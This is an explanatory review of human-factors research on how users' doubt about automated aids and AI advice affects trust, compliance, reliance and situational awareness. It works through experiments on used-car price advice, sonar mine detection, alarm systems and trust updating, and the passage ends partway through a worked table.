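# When users doubt an automated system: effects on trust, compliance and situational awareness

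## Doubt, trust, compliance and situational awareness: what they mean and how they are measured

Doubt is a user's belief that a system may be wrong, about one answer or in general. People who use automated systems often have such doubts. For example, a driver may doubt her navigation aid when it directs her onto a road that, as far as she remembers, jams every afternoon at five. She may be right, or the aid may have traffic data that she lacks. Pilots have similar doubts about warnings, factory operators about automatic controllers, doctors about software that reads scans, and many people about chatbots.

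Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, examine how doubt affects performance. Doubt can lead a user to reject good instructions as well as bad ones. Its effect on performance depends largely on whether it improves discrimination, which means following correct advice more often than incorrect advice. If discrimination stays the same, users simply follow less advice of every kind, which usually hurts performance when the system is right most of the time.

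### Trust, misuse and disuse

In *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definition researchers still use, Lee and See (2004) define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a machine or another person, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. They distinguish this attitude from behaviour. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes a person's intention, and the person acts on that intention if circumstances allow. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may run out of time to switch it on, while one who distrusts it may use it because there is no alternative. Researchers therefore measure trust with questionnaires and record behaviour separately, and the link between the two is often weak. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people making decisions with AI advice, and they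 argue that trust scores do not show whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

Reliability is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. Calibration is how closely trust, or the rate at which people follow advice, matches that reliability. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They also consider how specific trust is, meaning whether it attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver who doubts her navigation aid only about five o'clock traffic has a specific doubt. If she doubts the whole device, her doubt cannot help her choose between its good routes and its bad ones.

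Trusting automation too much or too little does harm. The cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after a fault in its navigation system, and the crew did not intervene before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined the terms the field now uses for such failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and abuse is designers or managers automating a job without regard for the people left working with the result. For a single piece of advice, misuse means accepting incorrect advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, so a user who neglects an alarm may be responding sensibly to its record.

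### Compliance and reliance

A warning system gives its user information even when it is silent, because silence implies that nothing is wrong. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, Meyer (2001) proposed that trust in such systems has two dimensions, compliance and reliance. Meyer (2004) used both in a general analysis, *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*. His example is a simplified cockpit warning for ice in the carburettor, which can cause engine failure. A pilot who acts against the ice when the warning comes on is complying, while one who does nothing because the warning is off is relying on the system.

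*Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning* reports an experiment that separately varied the share of alarms that were genuine and the share of silences that were safe. As expected, people's response times and the thresholds they set for responding showed that compliance depended on how often alarms were genuine, but not on how often silences were safe. Reliance depended on both, although it was expected to depend only on how often silences were safe. False alarms, which can outnumber true ones whenever the danger is rare, therefore affect both compliance and reliance.

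People can also keep complying with warnings that are worthless. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, students did a visual detection task in a simulated production setting, with a warning light whose validity differed between groups. They only partly adjusted to its validity and kept responding to worthless warnings until the end. The worthless warning was hardest to ignore when the display merged it with the information they were judging.

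Compliance here means doing what a system advises or what its alarm calls for. Whether it is good or bad depends only on whether the advice was correct. Papers on AI advice usually call this "reliance", but Meyer's term is worth keeping, since acting on advice carries different risks from staying idle because no alarm has sounded.

### Where doubt comes from

Users who see a system fail trust it less afterwards. In the experiments that Lee and See review, the drop is largest right after the fault, and trust then recovers over time if the fault goes away. Trust may not recover if a user switches to manual control, because she may no longer see how the automation performs and so has little evidence that it has improved. When people judge a system's record, they give the most weight to its worst behaviour. A small fault with unpredictable results can damage trust more than a large but constant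 one, presumably because users can learn to work around the constant one. In several experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce trust in other, independent controllers.

Doubt also comes from what users hear, such as a manufacturer's statement that a system is imperfect or a colleague's complaint about it. People who know of a fault in advance often keep using the faulty system, whereas people who expect perfection may abandon a system at its first error. Hearsay can work against the evidence. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the false-alarm rate counteracted this effect.

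Another factor is the user's confidence in her own ability, which need not depend on evidence about the system. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors lowered trust and use more among drivers in a familiar city than among drivers in an unfamiliar one. That may be reasonable, since a driver who knows the streets can navigate without the aid. But Lee and See also describe an experiment in which participants had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, even though its performance was based on their own behaviour and was exactly as good as theirs.

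The source of a doubt affects how useful it is. A mistake the user has seen is evidence about the system, though perhaps only about one kind of case. A general warning lowers expectations without showing which answers to reject. Self-confidence helps to the extent that the user knows better than the system in each case.

### When doubt pays

Advice can be correct or incorrect and the user can follow it or reject it, which makes four outcomes. Two of them, following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, are what she wants; the others are disuse and misuse. Their frequencies depend on the system's reliability r, the rate c at which she follows correct advice, and the rate w at which she follows incorrect advice. In a task with only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one leaves the right one, so

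accuracy = r·c + (1 − r)(1 − w)

The first term is the share of all cases in which the user follows correct advice, and the second is the share in which the user rejects incorrect advice. If there are more than two possible answers, the second term becomes an upper limit, because a user who rejects one wrong answer may choose another.

A user who never doubts has c = 1 and w = 1, and her accuracy is simply r. Subtracting r from the formula gives what doubt adds, which is (1 − r)(1 − w) − r(1 − c). Doubt raises accuracy above that of plain obedience only when

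(1 − r)(1 − w) > r(1 − c)

For doubt to help, she must reject more incorrect advice than correct advice. Equivalently, the ratio of her two rejection rates, (1 − w)/(1 − c), must exceed the odds that the system is right, r/(1 − r). If the system is right half the time, she need only reject incorrect advice at a higher rate than correct advice. If it is right 75% of the time, she must reject incorrect advice at more than three times the rate of correct advice, and at 90%, more than nine times.

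Accuracy counts all errors equally, but in real tasks some errors are usually worse than others. If accepting incorrect advice is k times as bad as rejecting correct advice, the left side of the inequality is multiplied by k. Someone for whom misuse would be disastrous can then doubt much more than accuracy alone would justify.

### A worked case: advice on used-car prices

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment that fits this arithmetic. Their 240 participants lived in Germany or Austria and had some experience of buying or assessing used cars, but none was a professional dealer. Each decided whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high. They saw photographs and specifications of each car, along with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model. Three car experts had independently established the right answers.

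The experimenters picked the listings so that 12 of the 16 pieces of advice were correct. This fixes r at 0.75, so r does not measure the model's skill at pricing cars. The task has two possible answers, as the formula requires. Mishra and colleagues themselves plot accuracy as 0.75 times the rate of following correct advice plus 0.25 times the rate of overriding incorrect advice.

The groups differed in transparency, meaning information about how a system reached its advice or how sure it is. One group of 60 saw only the model's overall verdict. The group given the most information, also 60 people, saw the overall verdict and separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, each with a short explanation. The remaining participants received either the separate verdicts or an explanation, but not both.

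| Outcome | Share of all cases | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User follows correct advice | r·c | 50.8% | 58.0% |
| User rejects correct advice (disuse) | r(1 − c) | 24.2% | 17.0% |
| User follows incorrect advice (misuse) | (1 − r)w | 14.1% | 16.1% |
| User rejects incorrect advice | (1 − r)(1 − w) | 10.9% | 8.9% |

The AI's advice was correct 75% of the time, so both groups would have scored 75% by always agreeing with it. People who saw only the overall verdict followed 67.8% of the correct advice and overrode 43.8% of the incorrect advice, for an accuracy of about 62% (0.75 × 0.678 + 0.25 × 0.438). People who saw the fullest display followed 77.4% of the correct advice and overrode 35.4% of the incorrect advice, for an accuracy of about 67%.

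The table shows that people who saw only the overall verdict rejected correct advice in 24.2% of all cases and incorrect advice in only 10.9%. They were about 1.4 times as likely to reject advice when it was incorrect, but at this reliability the ratio had to reach three for their rejections to break even, counting both kinds of error equally. The fullest display raised it to about 1.6. If accepting incorrect advice (misuse) had been more than 2.2 times as harmful as rejecting correct advice (disuse), the rejections by people who saw only the verdict would have been worthwhile overall.

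It would be natural to credit the fuller display with helping people spot errors, and that would be mostly mistaken. Write f for the share of all advice that a person follows, correct or not. The accuracy formula then splits in two:

accuracy = [f·r + (1 − f)(1 − r)] + 2r(1 − r)(c − w)

The bracketed term is the score of someone who follows a share f of the advice at random, and the last term is the gain from discrimination. Between the two groups, f rose from 65% to 74%, which raised the bracketed term from about 57% to about 62%. Discrimination added a little over four points in one group and a little under five in the other. Nearly all of the gain between groups therefore came from people agreeing more often with a system that was usually right. Mishra and colleagues reach the same conclusion by a different method and connect it to what earlier researchers called the blind-adherence paradox.

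Indiscriminate doubt lowers c and w by the same amount, d, which changes the user's accuracy by −(2r − 1)d. At 75% reliability, a general warning that made people follow the system's advice ten percentage points less often, whether the advice was right or wrong, would lower their accuracy by five percentage points. The same warning would improve their accuracy if the system were right less than half the time.

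The experiment also gave some participants an apparent reason to doubt the AI by showing them when its verdict from the photographs contradicted its verdict from the specifications. Seeing the contradiction barely changed how often they overrode incorrect advice (46.7%, against 46.2% for participants who could not see it). When the two verdicts agreed, seeing the agreement cut overrides of incorrect advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. The AI was right equally often whether its verdicts agreed or clashed, but participants got no feedback and so had no way to learn this.

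These results are limited evidence about doubt itself, because Mishra and colleagues did not induce it, and a participant who departed from the advice may simply have preferred her own judgement of the car. Mishra and colleagues describe the AI as more accurate than the average participant, which is plausible, but they did not measure this directly because no group judged the listings unaided. The figures for incorrect advice rest on only 16 different listings. Still, the shortfall extends beyond used cars. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone.

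### Situational awareness and how to test it

A user can make the right decision about one piece of advice and still have a poor idea of what is going on. Situational awareness is a person's perception of the current situation, her understanding of it and her anticipation of what comes next. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley treats these as three levels. A driver who notices brake lights ahead has the first. She reaches the second when she understands that the lane is stopping, and the third when she foresees that the queue will block her exit. (AI researchers also use the phrase for a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, which is a different subject.)

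People are poor at rating their own awareness, because they cannot report what they failed to notice and because a good or bad result biases their memory. Endsley's alternative is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. Researchers first analyse what an operator in the job needs to know and write questions that cover all of it. They then run a simulation, freeze it at a random moment, blank the displays, ask the operator some of the questions and resume the simulation. In a version for nuclear control rooms, a question at the third level asks how the level in the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under pressure, will develop over the next few minutes. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record and count each as right if it falls within a set tolerance.

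Random timing and a wide range of questions keep operators from preparing. If they knew the questions would be about altitude, for example, they would watch the altimeter and neglect the rest. Endsley also tested whether the interruptions harm performance. Six former fighter pilots flew 90 simulated missions, some with a freeze, some in which they expected a freeze that did not come, and some with neither. Their kills and losses did not differ significantly between the three conditions, but with only six pilots, this result rules out only a large effect.

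SAGAT tests what operators remember while their screens are blank, which limits its use in studying automation. An operator who can't recall a figure but knows exactly where to find it scores no better than one who has no idea where to look. The method also needs a simulation that researchers can stop, which is why most studies of AI advice, which present separate cases on a web page, have no comparable measure.

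### Two predictions about doubt and awareness

One prediction is that doubt makes people watch the situation more closely, since trust may lead them to watch less. Lee and See describe a loop in which people monitor a trusted system less, miss its occasional faults and so go on trusting it. In the experiments they review, operators with several tasks often missed failures of highly reliable automation, and experienced pilots did no better than novices. Operators whose only job was to monitor caught almost all of the failures. The evidence that comes closest to direct support is from pilots who used a partly reliable predictor of aircraft movement. Knowing that it was imperfect helped them divide their attention sensibly between the prediction and the raw data.

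The rival prediction is that doubt draws limited attention away from the task. A user who suspects a system has to check it, which leaves her less time for the road or the patient. Lee and See mention drivers who were in a double bind because they had little trust in automated hazard signs and little confidence in themselves, and their workload went up. Mishra and colleagues point to a related danger in earlier work on transparency. People who could see how a model reached its prediction were sometimes less likely to notice its large errors, because they studied the model's reasoning and neglected the case.

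This evidence does not settle which prediction is right. The complacency experiments show the effects of too much trust, but not that less trust has the opposite effects. A higher workload does not necessarily mean lower awareness, since a busy driver may be looking at the right things. Both predictions may hold, depending on how a user checks the system. The pilots could check the predictor against raw data about the aircraft, so checking it largely meant watching the situation. A user who can check an adviser only by reading its explanations has to look away from the case. SAGAT could distinguish between the predictions because its questions concern the situation, and an operator who had focused on the aid would answer them less well.

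Few researchers have run that test. Most of the older work tried to explain why people trust automation too much, using missed failures and a ship running aground as its main examples, and it treated distrust mainly as a cause of disuse. Evidence on the effects of doubt therefore has to come from experiments with other aims, in which doubt often arose on its own and the experimenters recorded only some of its effects.

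## A mine-detection aid that raises false alarms

Navies search for mines by scanning the seabed with sonar. The scans produce more images than operators can easily study, and many harmless objects are about the size of a mine. Automatic target recognition software marks whatever looks like a mine, and the operator decides whether it is one. Designers usually make the software quick to raise an alarm, so operators have good reason to doubt its alarms.

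*The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021) examined how people use a mine-detection aid that raises false alarms, and whether telling them how often it does so helps. The 70 participants were young adults at Dalhousie University in Canada with no experience of sonar. Each looked at sonar images, half of which contained an artificial mine, and clicked either on the mine or on a "no mine" button. Everyone did two blocks of 50 images unaided and two blocks of 100 with the aid, which drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine.

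Each participant used the aid at a lower and a higher false-alarm setting. The higher setting also caught more mines, so the aid was correct on 83% of the images at both settings.

| Per 100 images, half with mines | Lower setting | Higher setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines the aid marked | 39 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Empty images the aid marked | 6 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Share of alarms that were true | 87% | 79% |
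| Share of silences that were safe | 80% | 88% |

All participants heard that the aid was imperfect and saw examples of its errors. Before each aided block, one group also heard whether the false-alarm rate was high or low, and the percentage. The other group had to judge the aid from what they saw, since nobody got feedback after the training block. The script exaggerated how often false alarms occurred by presenting 12% and 24% as shares of all trials, when they were shares of only the images without mines.

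Even so, the informed group trusted the aid more. The difference was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in trust scores. The false-alarm setting had no significant effect on trust. The paper concludes that false alarms reduced trust among uninformed participants, but its analysis does not show this.

Knocton and colleagues measured how readily people reported a mine, using an index on which lower numbers mean more readily. They did not report separately how often people followed true and false alarms. In the uninformed group, the index fell from 1.12 at the lower setting to 1.01 at the higher one, so people reported more mines when the aid did. In the informed group, it barely changed (1.12 and 1.09). Knocton and colleagues regard the uninformed group's shift as a fault because mines were equally common in both blocks. A navy might still accept the shift, because missing a mine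 can be so dangerous.

Knowing the false-alarm rate did not make people significantly better at telling mines from empty seabed. This is unsurprising, because the rate does not show which alarms are false. The aid itself did not help much either. Across both groups, accuracy was 70% in the first unaided block and 84% in the second, after practice, compared with 81% and 82% at the aid's lower and higher settings. At the higher setting, people were significantly worse at telling mines from empty seabed than in the second unaided block. The aid was about as accurate as they were, so if its errors had been independent of theirs, an ideal way of combining the two judgements would have reached about 90% accuracy.

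### Why most of a good detector's alarms can be false

At least 79% of the alarms in this experiment were true, because half the images contained mines. Real mines are much rarer. Suppose 5% of images contain a mine, and a better detector catches 90% of mines and wrongly marks 10% of empty images. Out of 1,000 images, it marks 45 of the 50 with mines and 95 of the 950 without, so only 45 of its 140 alarms (32%) are true.

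This share is the positive predictive value of the alarms. If h is the share of mines the detector catches, f the share of empty images it wrongly marks and p the share of images with mines, then

positive predictive value = h·p / [h·p + f(1 − p)]

When p is small, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the true ones. With mines in 5% of images, the positive predictive value of the experiment's aid would drop to about 25% at the lower setting and 16% at the higher one. But silence becomes very reliable. The detector in the example is silent on 860 images, only five of which contain mines, so its silence is right 99.4% of the time. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, argue that operators learn these two predictive values from experience, more than the detector's underlying rates h and f.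 An operator can therefore have a low opinion of a technically good detector.

Designers could make the alarms more believable by raising the threshold for sounding one. They seldom do, because in most safety work they try to miss as few dangerous events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) calls this the fail-safe approach. With a stricter threshold, the detector in the example might catch 80% of mines and wrongly mark about 4% of empty images. It would find 40 mines per 1,000 images and raise about 40 false alarms, so about half its alarms would be true. The more lenient threshold finds five more mines but raises about 55 more false alarms, or 11 for each extra mine. The lenient threshold is better if missing a mine is more than 11 times as bad as a false alarm.

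That calculation assumes that the operator responds to every alarm. But false alarms at the lenient threshold might lead her to ignore some alarms at random, whereas she would have responded to every alarm at the stricter one. If she ignores more than one in nine, she finds fewer than 40 mines, and the lenient threshold no longer helps her find more.

### Crying wolf

After many false alarms, people respond slowly to new ones or ignore them, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey and colleagues studied it in a simulated chemical plant, where 56 students checked the quality of containers while ordering supplies. An alarm system flagged faulty containers, and the students could not check whether it was right. The system was the same for everyone, but faults were more common in some groups than in others, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90% across groups.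 The students practised with the system and then saw its exact record.

By the second half of the experiment, students responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to almost all alarms when 70% or 90% were true. In the three groups where half the alarms or fewer were true, 16 of the 35 students ignored more than 90% of alarms. Another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

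The students who ignored nearly every alarm were behaving sensibly under the experiment's rules, which rewarded every correct decision and penalised every wrong one equally. They could not tell true alarms from false ones, so when most alarms were false, ignoring them all gave the most correct decisions and left more time for the orders. But it also meant missing every fault the system had caught, which would be a terrible policy for mines. In the 32% example, responding to an alarm is worthwhile if missing a mine is at least a little over twice as bad as responding to a false alarm.

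The sonar experiment was unlikely to produce a cry-wolf effect, because its alarms were true about as often as the alarms that students nearly always obeyed in the chemical-plant experiment. Its finding that more false alarms did not lower trust may not hold at sea.

### Checking the alarm

Operators can often check for themselves instead of obeying or ignoring an alarm. In a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 new students open an image of each container that always showed whether the container was faulty. Opening and reading the image took about eight seconds, during which the students could not work on their orders.

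The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, most students checked nearly every alarm, and none ignored 90% or more. Doubt improved discrimination here because students could check the alarms. They made correct decisions on 98% of alarms in that group, compared with 87% in the group where 90% of alarms were true, because students who believed the alarms often obeyed them without checking.

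Checking the alarms slowed the students, though. In the three groups with the least believable alarms, they completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment, where students could not check. The students also seemed to fear misses more than false alarms, although the penalties were equal. Many accepted a one-in-ten risk of responding to a false alarm when 90% of alarms were true, but students would not accept the same risk of ignoring a true alarm when only 10% were true. Making the checks more laborious did not bring back the cry-wolf effect, but adding another task led students to ignore more alarms.

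Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found the same general pattern. People more often obeyed alarms without checking when more of the alarms were true, and checked more often when the system was worse. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, describe the resulting dilemma that ignoring alarms harms safety but checking all of them harms productivity. They tested alarms that indicate how likely a danger is, which should help operators decide where to look.

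At eight seconds a check, an operator would need about 19 minutes to check all 140 alarms in 1,000 images. If the false alarms also made her doubt the detector when it raised no alarm, and she checked every image, she would need more than two hours.

### Whether doubt spreads to silence

In principle, false alarms should not weaken users' reliance on an all-clear, because they are evidence about alarms, and a detector that raises too many of them usually misses little. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, by Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, describes the experiment, mentioned earlier, in which false alarms weakened reliance but misses did not weaken compliance. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of numbers after seeing a red cue (threat) or a green one (no threat). Two of the four groups had green cues that were right 90% of the time in both, but red cues that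 were right 95% of the time in one and 75% in the other. The students in the 95% group relied on the green cues, while those in the 75% group made no measurable use of them.

A common explanation for why only false alarms have this wider effect is that people notice them more easily than misses. That fits this experiment poorly, because every trial had a visible cue and ended with feedback. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear misses more than false alarms, so any doubt about the system makes them less willing to do nothing. The doubt hurt performance, as all four groups did worse than if they had followed the cues.

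*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; published as a journal article in 2007) found that doubt spread in a similar way, from an aid's alarms to its silence. Thirty-two students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge for failures. Some had no aid and some had a perfect one. A third group's aid caught every failure but also raised 32 false alarms in 80 trials, and a fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect. Those whose aid raised false alarms could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they apparently kept watching it, because their tracking during silence was much worse than that of students with the perfect aid. Misses, by contrast, did not slow people's responses to true alarms.

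The students with the false-alarm-prone aid were good at telling true alarms from false ones. They followed 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones, so they handled about 81% of alarms correctly. Obeying every alarm would have been correct only 56% of the time. But they took 1.7 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.4 seconds for students with the perfect aid, probably because they double-checked. They also detected failures less accurately than students who had no aid, so being able to tell an aid's good advice from its bad advice does not guarantee that the aid is worth having.

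The chemical-plant experiments suggest otherwise. When students there could not check anything, they relied on silence almost completely as long as it was safe at least 86% of the time, however bad the alarms were. When they could check, the group with the worst alarms relied on silence most, but that group also had the safest silence, so the design could not separate the two influences. Checking a container also took eight seconds, whereas the gauge and the number grids in the other experiments were in plain view. People may extend their doubt to silence mainly when checking is easy. Dixon and colleagues suggest another possibility: their students may have watched the gauge during silence to be ready for the next alarm, not because they distrusted the silence.

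None of these experiments tested situational awareness. In a survey of 26 air traffic controllers, *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) found that 73% reported a higher workload because of false conflict alerts and 38% reported less situational awareness. This is weak evidence because people judge their own awareness poorly, but it fits the idea that checking false alarms takes attention from everything else.

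### The 70% threshold

In 2007 Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to do more good than harm. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues describe the method in *Separation Management* (2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons between people working with an imperfect aid and people working without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better or worse, then fitted a line relating the scores to reliability. The line crossed zero at a reliability of 70% (95% confidence interval 63% to 77%). *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* puts the threshold at around 75% and adds that people may keep using an aid below that level even when they would do better to ignore it.

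Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis with 34 comparisons from 12 studies, measuring how large each effect was. They estimated the threshold at 65%, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of the 12 studies found that aids made performance worse. Both came from the same research group and used very similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley. Without those two studies, there would be no threshold to estimate. Tasks across the 12 studies ranged from baggage screening to flying, and in one visual-search experiment an aid that was right 67% of the time helped a great deal.

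Reliability is also an awkward measure when danger is rare. If 5% of images contain mines, a detector that never sounds an alarm is right 95% of the time but useless. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. Its reliability was above the whole confidence interval if they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below it if they counted none. Positive predictive value, an alternative measure, had no reliable relationship across the studies with how much an aid helped.

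The threshold must also depend on how well people do unaided. The sonar aid was right 83% of the time, well above 70%, but did not help participants who had learned to find mines about as well by themselves. People may also make poor use of an aid that is better than they are. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, people with a highly sensitive aid performed nearly as badly as the least efficient models of how to combine two judgements. Wiczorek and Meyer gave 80 students an aid that was either better or worse than an unaided person at spotting faulty products. The students used the better aid too little and the worse one too much. Feedback after each decision led them to use the better aid more, but did not stop them from following the worse one.

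## A picture-matching aid: how trust moves after each right and wrong answer

Researchers at the University of Michigan asked people to rate their trust in an aid after each of its answers, because a rating taken at the end of an experiment does not show which events raised or lowered trust.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, gave 35 students 60 puzzles each. Every puzzle showed a three-dimensional object and five pictures, one of them of the same object from another angle. Students picked a picture within 15 seconds and rated their confidence in the choice. An aid then displayed the object it had recognised in the chosen picture, in effect confirming the choice if that object matched the one in the puzzle. Students clicked "I was right" or "I was wrong", saw the correct answer and rated their trust in the aid. Their first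 and final answers each earned two points if right and lost two if wrong.

The aid checked the student's work, as pharmacy software might check whether a bottle holds the prescribed drug. Kim and colleagues imagine a pharmacist who fills a bottle with the wrong drug and software that misidentifies it as the right one.

On 70% of trials the aid recognised the picture correctly, and on 20% it took it for something else. On the remaining 10% it displayed the puzzle's object whatever the student had picked, so it was correct only if she was. The two answers could combine in five ways:

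| Student's first answer | Aid's recognition of her picture | What this implied about her answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Correct | Right (true) |
| Right | Incorrect | Wrong (false) |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong (true) |
| Wrong | Incorrect: some third object | Wrong (true) |
| Wrong | Incorrect: the puzzle's object | Right (false) |

An incorrect recognition could still be useful. If a student picked the wrong picture and the aid took it for some third object, the mismatch correctly signalled that she had made a mistake. Kim and colleagues call this case "simply incorrect". If the aid took her wrong picture for the puzzle's object, it confirmed her mistake, which they call incorrect reassurance. They published averages for only these two cases:

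| Average | Simply incorrect | Incorrect reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Change in trust, in points | −0.8 | −7.0 |
| Correct final answers | 62.7% | 24.2% |
| Time to final answer | 4.8 seconds | 3.3 seconds |
| Time to first answer | 12.5 seconds | 12.1 seconds |
| Confidence in first answer, out of 100 | 42.6 | 52.0 |

According to the longer abstract of *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, incorrect reassurance reduced trust the most and led to the worst final accuracy of all five combinations. Trust fell second most when the aid contradicted a right answer. Students also made their final choice faster after incorrect reassurance, presumably because the aid's agreement gave them no reason to look again. Confidence and the time to the first answer did not differ significantly between the two cases, as one would expect, because the aid had not yet answered.

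These averages come from few trials. The aid could wrongly reassure a student on only about six of her 60 trials, and only if her first answer was wrong. Four students were never wrongly reassured. The paper's text also gives the gap in trust as 9.0 points, but the averages in its table are 6.2 points apart.

Kim and colleagues attribute the larger loss of trust to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. But the aid's two errors differed in more than their results. In the simply incorrect case, students got a correct warning for the wrong reason, so a student who cared only about her own answer had little reason to trust the aid less. A fairer test of outcome bias would compare good and bad results after the same error.

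### What a single answer does to trust

Two years earlier, Yang, Schemanske and Searle had made such a comparison in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021). Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each, then spent four minutes writing down what they knew about four famous people, which made the pictures harder to remember. In each of 40 trials, they saw two pictures and chose the one they had seen before. An aid then recommended the left or right picture. Participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

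| First answer | Aid's advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Correct | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Correct | Right | +1.2 |
| Right | Incorrect | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Incorrect | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Incorrect | Wrong | −5.0 |

The table leaves out cases in which people changed their first answer after the aid supported it, because they almost never did. Only one participant ever abandoned a wrong answer that the aid had supported. Yet incorrect reassurance lowered trust by 4.2 points, less than the 5.0 points lost when people gave up a right answer because of incorrect advice. Incorrect reassurance may therefore not always be the error that damages trust most.

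To isolate the effect of the aid's answer, Yang and colleagues compared cases with the same first and final answers. When both were right, incorrect advice lowered trust by 3.7 points and correct advice raised it by 1.2. When both were wrong, incorrect advice lowered trust by 4.2 points and correct advice raised it by 1.6. Incorrect advice therefore changed trust roughly three times as much as correct advice. In standard deviations (Cohen's d), the differences were 0.62 and 0.66, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

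Outcome bias was weaker. When the participant's first answer was right and the aid's advice was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant switched to the wrong picture and by 3.7 if they did not (d = 0.36). Trust fell less when the bad advice did no harm, although it was equally strong evidence that the aid could be wrong. When the advice was correct, the final result made no significant difference to trust. Yang and colleagues suggest that people protect their self-esteem by giving the aid too little credit for correcting their mistakes, but did not test this.

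The result is also hard to separate from the participant's own decision, because incorrect advice did harm only if she followed it. She may have lost trust in the aid more because it misled her than because the result was bad. Similarly, in an earlier face-recognition experiment described in *Fluency Over Adequacy* (2018), trust dropped much more after people had accepted an incorrect suggestion than after they had rejected one. Exploratory analyses in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021) found that trust fell after people had trusted an AI system on a case where it did worse than they did. Their next judgements were also less accurate, although the system was better than they were on average.

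Yang and colleagues also found a contrast effect, meaning that people judged the aid against their own performance. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a wrong first answer, but by only 1.2 when the participant had already been right (d = 0.53). Incorrect advice seemed to lower trust more when the participant had been right at first, but this difference was small and not statistically significant (d = 0.24, p = 0.07). Yang and colleagues treat the contrast effect as a bias, but it may be partly sensible, since trust concerns whether an aid will help, and an aid that is right only when its user is right doesn't make the user more accurate.

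### Whether errors really weigh more than successes

Other laboratories have found the same imbalance. Yu, Conway and colleagues report that failures affect trust more than successes do, and that trust changes more slowly as people get to know a system. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found that a fault-finding aid's failures affected both trust and complacency more than its correct recommendations did.

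Larger drops do not by themselves show a bias against machines that err, however. Suppose a user estimates the percentage of an aid's answers that are correct and updates the estimate after each one. A standard model of learning, the delta rule, moves the estimate a fixed fraction a of the way towards the latest outcome, which counts as 100 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

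If a user estimates the aid's reliability at 80, a correct answer (scored 100) is 20 points away and an error (scored 0) is 80 points away, so an error moves the estimate four times as far. If the aid is right 80% of the time, correct answers are also four times as common as errors, so the estimate stays close to 80. With an aid that is right 75% of the time, an unbiased user would react three times as strongly to errors as to correct answers, which is about the ratio Yang and colleagues observed.

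A user is biased against errors if their trust moves a larger fraction of the way after an error than after a correct answer. In the following sequence, trust starts at 80 and the aid gets four answers right and one wrong, exactly as expected. One user's trust moves 5% of the way after every answer, while the other's moves 5% after correct answers and 10% after errors.

| Aid's answer | Estimate if errors and successes weigh the same | Estimate if errors weigh double |
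|---|---|---|
| Start | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Correct | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| Correct | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Correct | 82.9 | 82.9 |
| Correct | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Incorrect | 79.5 | 75.3 |

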